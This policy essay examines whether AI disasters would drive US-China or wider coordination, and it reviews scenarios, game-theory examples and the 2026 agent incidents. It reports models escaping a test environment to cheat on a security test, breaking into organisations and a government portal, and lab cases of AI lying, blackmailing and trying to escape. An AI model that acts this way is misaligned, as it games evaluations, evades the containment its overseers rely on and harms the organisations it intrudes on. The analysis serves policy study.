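A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but people might never learn that AI had contributed to it. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. If the virus were engineered, investigators would have to find its origin and then show that its makers had needed an AI system's help, which the virus itself might not reveal. The AI company's records could show this, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a freely downloadable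 model that leaves no records with a company.

Even clear proof might not turn people against AI. Researchers would probably be using AI to look for vaccines and treatments, and companies could argue that the world needed better systems to detect the next virus. Governments might then fund more AI development. They would also be busy with the pandemic, perhaps for years, while the companies continued their work.

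The researchers point to earlier attacks on infrastructure that did not need AI. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression abroad. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States. The company stopped its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The pipeline attack was technically simpler but made a stronger impression because it disrupted daily life.

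AI's role in such an attack would probably be easier to show than in a pandemic. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had carried out most of a hacking campaign. But people have heard about such attacks for years, and if each is only slightly worse than the last, perhaps no single attack will prompt action. Much of the anger would also go to whoever launched the attack. If a hostile state did so during a wider conflict, few people would be thinking about rules for AI developers.

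Anthropic's response to the 2025 campaign shows how an attack can strengthen the case for more AI. The company argued that the same abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. This argument has some merit because defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It would be weaker if serious disruption continued despite the new defences.

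Preparation could help meet some of the criteria. Rules requiring companies to keep records and report incidents would make attribution easier. Regular public reports could help people notice gradual change. In experiments with climate data, people saw more urgency when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a curve of rising temperatures. Reports on AI could similarly state whether a system had crossed a defined threshold.

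The backlash criterion is also stricter than some useful agreements require. Halting AI development would need strong public opposition, but the treaties after Chernobyl did not limit nuclear power. A disaster that doesn't provoke a strong backlash could still lead governments to exchange warnings, though the researchers who proposed the criteria would not consider that enough.

### Learning the wrong lesson

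Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any AI disaster humanity survives would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People could therefore blame the disaster on the system's weakness. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a bioweapon, the AI's developer could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

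They also argue that people get used to warnings. In laboratory tests, AI systems have lied to their developers, attempted blackmail and tried to escape, but there has been little response. Each case looked contrived or harmless, and by the next one such behavior was no longer news.

Soares (2022) had made a broader objection three years earlier in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, which treated COVID-19 as a practice run. After a pandemic that killed millions, governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should have been easy because only a few researchers wanted to do the work and no large industry depended on it. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous economic interests behind them, and the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is harder to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares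 acknowledge in a note that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but there had been little coordination between countries.

Commenters on Soares's post replied that COVID-19 is only one example. The United States responded forcefully to September 11, and after the Cold War it paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Many governments also repaired their computers before the year 2000, without waiting for a disaster. These cases show that governments can act on a threat, but none required rival powers to give up a profitable technology.

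In another reply, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous lc (2022) argued that the public treats pandemics as natural events but would have a company to blame for an AI disaster. lc thought Three Mile Island was a better comparison. No deaths were conclusively linked to that accident, but it led to regulation that, in lc's view, made new American reactors uneconomic. This overstates the accident's effect. It did make reactors harder to build, but orders had already fallen sharply in the 1970s because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. The example supports national regulation much better than an international agreement, because no treaty followed. The argument also depends on attributing the disaster to a company, which would be hard with an AI-assisted pandemic.

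Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares, commented on lc's post that a disaster could plausibly either delay advanced AI or bring it forward. He doubted that it would turn a badly failing response into a good one unless society was already close to succeeding.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. They note that after the attacks of 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw their chance. Officials who were ready to act could use an AI accident in the same way, even if a weak system had caused it. But the comparison also suggests that the best-prepared group will decide what a disaster means, and that group could just as easily want to build AI faster.

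### Hoping for a disaster and preparing for one

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, criticizes some of her allies for hoping for a warning shot. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she calls it callous to hope for what they are trying to prevent. She also thinks it is bad strategy, because a disaster persuades only people who already understand what it would mean.

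Elmore imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore argues that a disaster can work as a warning only if people already know that such an event would be evidence of danger, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. Three Mile Island supports her argument. Anti-nuclear campaigners had warned of an accident for years, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the real accident.

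The moral objection applies to people who wish for a disaster, but not to those who prepare for one, as fire brigades prepare for fires. Wilkinson and colleagues say that a crisis is not desirable and call their approach "explicitly second-best", after an agreement reached in advance. Elmore's strategic point is harder to answer, though it is an argument for preparing sooner. She concludes that campaigners should do the same persuasion whether or not a disaster comes. One reply to her post was that some choices do differ. Campaigners who expect a sudden opening might hold proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials before asking for anything, and avoid claims that would damage their credibility before the opening comes.

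Others who want strict limits on AI think no disaster is needed. They argue that concern about AI has grown quickly in 2026 and that job losses alone could create pressure for limits. They also think Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are the wrong comparisons, because politicians could usually survive such disasters and respond afterwards, while an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. Politicians who understood this, they argue, would treat AI like the threat of war. They prefer the example of nuclear weapons, because governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

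The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives this view some support. It harmed few people, yet several governments set up AI safety institutes in the following years, and a summit in Britain produced a non-binding international declaration.

The nuclear comparison is less encouraging. At first, governments that understood the bomb's power raced to build it. Disarmament talks failed, the Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949, and it did not agree with the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis caused few deaths, so the agreement that followed suggests that rivals can learn from a near miss. But their leaders had understood the danger for more than a decade before the crisis, and that understanding alone had not produced such an agreement.

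One risk of preparing for warning shots is that people convinced AI is dangerous have a reason to exaggerate ambiguous evidence. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that some critics think AI companies' reports of misbehaving models are already exaggerated. If campaigners present every minor failure as a warning shot, officials may be less likely to believe them about a serious one.

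## Whether rival powers reach agreement after an AI scare

The nuclear arms race showed that two governments can both fear a technology and still compete to build it. An example with invented numbers helps explain when fear would be enough to stop them.

Suppose two states can each race to build more capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100, and the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. The table shows one state's average result for two estimates of that risk.

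| Chance of catastrophe | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | 5 | −5 |
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −20 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −30 |

At 5 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and end up with −5, although both would have got 0 if they had both held back. At 20 per cent, racing is a mistake if the rival holds back, because the expected loss of 20 outweighs the gain of 10. If the rival races, however, the danger exists anyway, and a state that holds back is also left behind. Each state now wants to hold back as long as the other does, so the problem is now trust and verification.

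The switch happens at 10 per cent, where the expected loss equals the gain from racing alone. Above that point, the more afraid leaders are, the less they need to trust their rival. At 20 per cent, leaders do better by holding back only if they think the rival is more likely than not to do the same. At 50 per cent, a one-in-five chance that the rival will hold back is enough.

But a scare has to convince both governments. If one puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5, the second will race, and the first will race too if it expects that. A larger prize also makes restraint harder. If racing alone gained 30 instead of 10, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 30 per cent before either state had a reason to hold back.

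### Games about avoiding a shared loss

Economists and biologists have studied similar choices with real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it did not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the group.

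At a 90 per cent risk, five of the ten groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At a 50 per cent risk, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did. The failures at the lower risks made some sense. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If the whole group paid nothing, each student kept an average of €20 at a 50 per cent risk and €36 at 10 per cent. At 90 per cent, paying nothing left only €4 on average, yet half the groups failed.

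In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied how people cooperate when they do not know how much effort is enough to prevent a shared loss. They put 400 people into groups of ten. Players could propose a target and pledge contributions, but neither was binding. In half of the groups, everyone knew that 150 contributed chips would prevent the loss, and 18 of these 20 groups succeeded. Whether players knew the exact size of the loss made little difference. In the other half, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and most groups contributed so little that they were certain to fail.

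This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a system would become uncontrollable. After an accident, leaders could be convinced that the harm would be severe and still not know where the limit lies. The "red lines" that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend also get some support, because an agreed limit, even a partly arbitrary one, would give governments something definite to coordinate on.

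Rival states in an arms race often gain when others lose, but the players in these games did not, so the results may overstate how readily rivals cooperate. The results may also understate it, because governments can sometimes inspect one another or set penalties for breaking a pledge, and the students could not.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

The 2026 agent incidents are a first chance to see how governments respond to a real AI scare. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its own models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models were taking an internal security test without their usual safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped that environment to find the test's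 answers, although no one had told them to, and were outside it for several days before OpenAI realised.

Other companies then found cases of their own, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed one case in August. In September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The same month, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June. The agent had not obtained personal information, but Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government.

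The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also lists a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, among those that acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. That gave both governments some reason for concern, though the best-known cases were American.

Investigators could identify the AI systems responsible, which would be much harder after an AI-assisted pandemic. But they often depended on the companies to do it, and some intrusions were disclosed only months later. Of the eight criteria for warning shots, the incidents were weakest on making an impression. They did limited damage, and few people outside the affected organisations would have noticed them if the companies had kept quiet.

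### Dangerous AI or careless companies

The incidents led to a dispute over what had gone wrong. Ortutay reports that critics of the industry blamed many of them on lapses in the companies' own security, and there is good evidence for this. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in the Meta and Google cases, and its spokesperson said that the Meta episode involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's models had also received instructions to break into another machine as part of a fictional exercise. Carrying out such an instruction on a real network is harmful, but the people who left the network connected bear much of the blame.

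The OpenAI case is harder to explain this way, because the models left the test environment to cheat. The Center for AI Safety treats this as evidence of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The center also expects more escapes, because AI capabilities are improving faster than computer security.

Both explanations can be true. Weak barriers matter more when the model behind them looks for a way through, and stronger barriers would have prevented harm whatever the model was trying to do. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. If the cause is poor security, each country can set standards for its own companies, as the United States did for reactors after Three Mile Island. An international agreement makes more sense if governments think even careful companies cannot reliably contain their models.

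Even the main victim, Hugging Face, did not conclude that governments should restrict powerful models. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them for defence, so they turned to an open Chinese model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he considered control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

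### Public opinion and proposed laws

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and urged the US government to act. Public unease was already high. In a survey published in June and cited by the Center for AI Safety, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. The survey came out before the disclosures, so it does not measure their effect. Protesters also held 142 demonstrations across 42 states on 18 July, three days before OpenAI's announcement, but they were objecting to data centres and their effects on local communities.

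Members of Congress introduced two bills around the time of the first disclosures. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both bills fit the incidents well, especially the Frontier Act, which would cover models that a company uses only internally. Their timing alone does not prove that the incidents prompted them.

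In late September the United States still had no formal AI legislation, according to the German Marshall Fund, although the Trump administration had set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release. Companies acted faster. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the day after disclosing that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

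Some people in the industry wanted an international response. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that any joint slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was complying. The situation they described is close to the 20 per cent case in the illustration, where both sides would hold back if they could trust each other.

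### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks well before the incidents. They held formal talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure. They talked about working together on safety standards but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed American controls on chip exports.

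On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the proposal as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The American side again kept chip controls out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that issue. China's official account mentioned AI but did not address the proposal.

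Xi arrived in Washington three days later. By the end of his visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their published texts are nearly the same. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The fact sheet calls AI in general "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the same commitments but uses "artificial intelligence".

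The fact sheet does not define "incident", a serious omission because the two governments could disagree over whether the term covers a model that breaks into a company during a test or only one that damages a power grid. Bessent's original proposal had at least a rough threshold, national security. The published commitments also contain no deadline for reporting, no means of checking reports and no limit on AI development.

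The United States had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention the incident channel or the dialogue due that month.

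The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military decisions, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

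| Date in 2026 | Step | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| May | Discussion of shared safety standards | Any signed agreement |
| 20 September | US proposal to exchange notice of serious incidents | Chip controls |
| 25–26 September | Dialogue and incident channel announced | Definition of an incident, verification |
| 19–20 November | "Minimum guardrails"; human role in military decisions, according to US officials | Definition of the guardrails, means of carrying them out |

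### Whether the incidents caused the diplomacy

The case for a causal link rests mainly on what the governments agreed. Two months after OpenAI's disclosure, they announced a channel for AI incidents, which was more specific than the discussion of standards in May. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei had reported before the summit that American officials planned to raise the misuse of agentic systems, which can act on their own over many steps. During the week of Xi's visit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also asked the Security Council for systems to share incident reports.

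The dialogue is much weaker evidence. The two governments had held one in 2024, the leaders had discussed AI in May, and trade gave them reasons to keep meeting. American officials were also worried about deliberate attacks. Bessent said after Shenzhen that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that American companies needed to keep their lead. A government worried about such attacks might want an incident channel even if no AI had escaped from a test.

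Trump's public position also makes it hard to argue that the incidents changed his mind about the larger danger. On the day of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow development. According to Stan, China had dismissed the industry's proposal as fearmongering. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules that could hold the technology back when he was in Shenzhen.

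The incidents most likely influenced the subject of the talks more than the decision to hold them. The incident channel may be a small case of crisis-driven cooperation, but the dialogue probably is not, because similar talks already existed. The case for the channel would also be weaker if American officials had drafted the notification proposal before July.

In the terms of the illustration, both leaders behaved as if the risk were too low, or the prize too large, to hold back. Trump had written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Xi spoke more often about keeping AI under human control, but he did not offer to slow down either. Leaders with those beliefs give up little by agreeing to an incident channel, because each side can use it and keep racing. The channel could still build some trust if each government reported its own failures promptly and the other did not exploit them.

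The closest historical comparison is the early notification treaty that followed Chernobyl. The United States and China moved faster than states did after Chernobyl, announcing their channel about two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, but the treaty was binding and defined which accidents states had to report. Aligned politics was the least developed of the five historical conditions in 2026, and the Trump administration was trying to limit how far the talks could go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

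### A coalition led by the EU and China

China has begun to build a coalition on AI, but without the EU, its partner in the "Tragedy and Mobilization" scenario. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 member countries. Roytburg reports that none of them were major Western democracies. The proposal came a year before the Hugging Face disclosure, so the incidents cannot have prompted it.

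The scenario's Human Security Council enforces duties, whereas China presented its organisation to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies would not dominate the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries that join to get better access to AI may resist strict limits on it, but they would also not want to lose that access.

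The EU has concentrated on rules for its own market. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, while the US-China channel imposes no such legal duty. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the amendment in 2025, so it was not a response to the incidents.

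In 2024 the EU also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding agreement on the technology. The United States and Britain signed it too, but China did not. Governments negotiated the convention without a disaster to prompt them, though it largely exempts national security. The EU therefore had a domestic law and a treaty with its traditional partners, but no joint programme with China like the one in the scenario.

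Such a programme would also be less effective for AI than for food. In a famine, Europe and China could fund aid and share technology even if the United States stayed out. But they could not inspect or halt work inside American AI companies without Washington's help. The EU has some influence because it can set conditions for companies that sell there, but the AI Act mainly covers systems that companies put on the market or into use. The 2026 agent incidents happened during testing and training, before or outside that stage.
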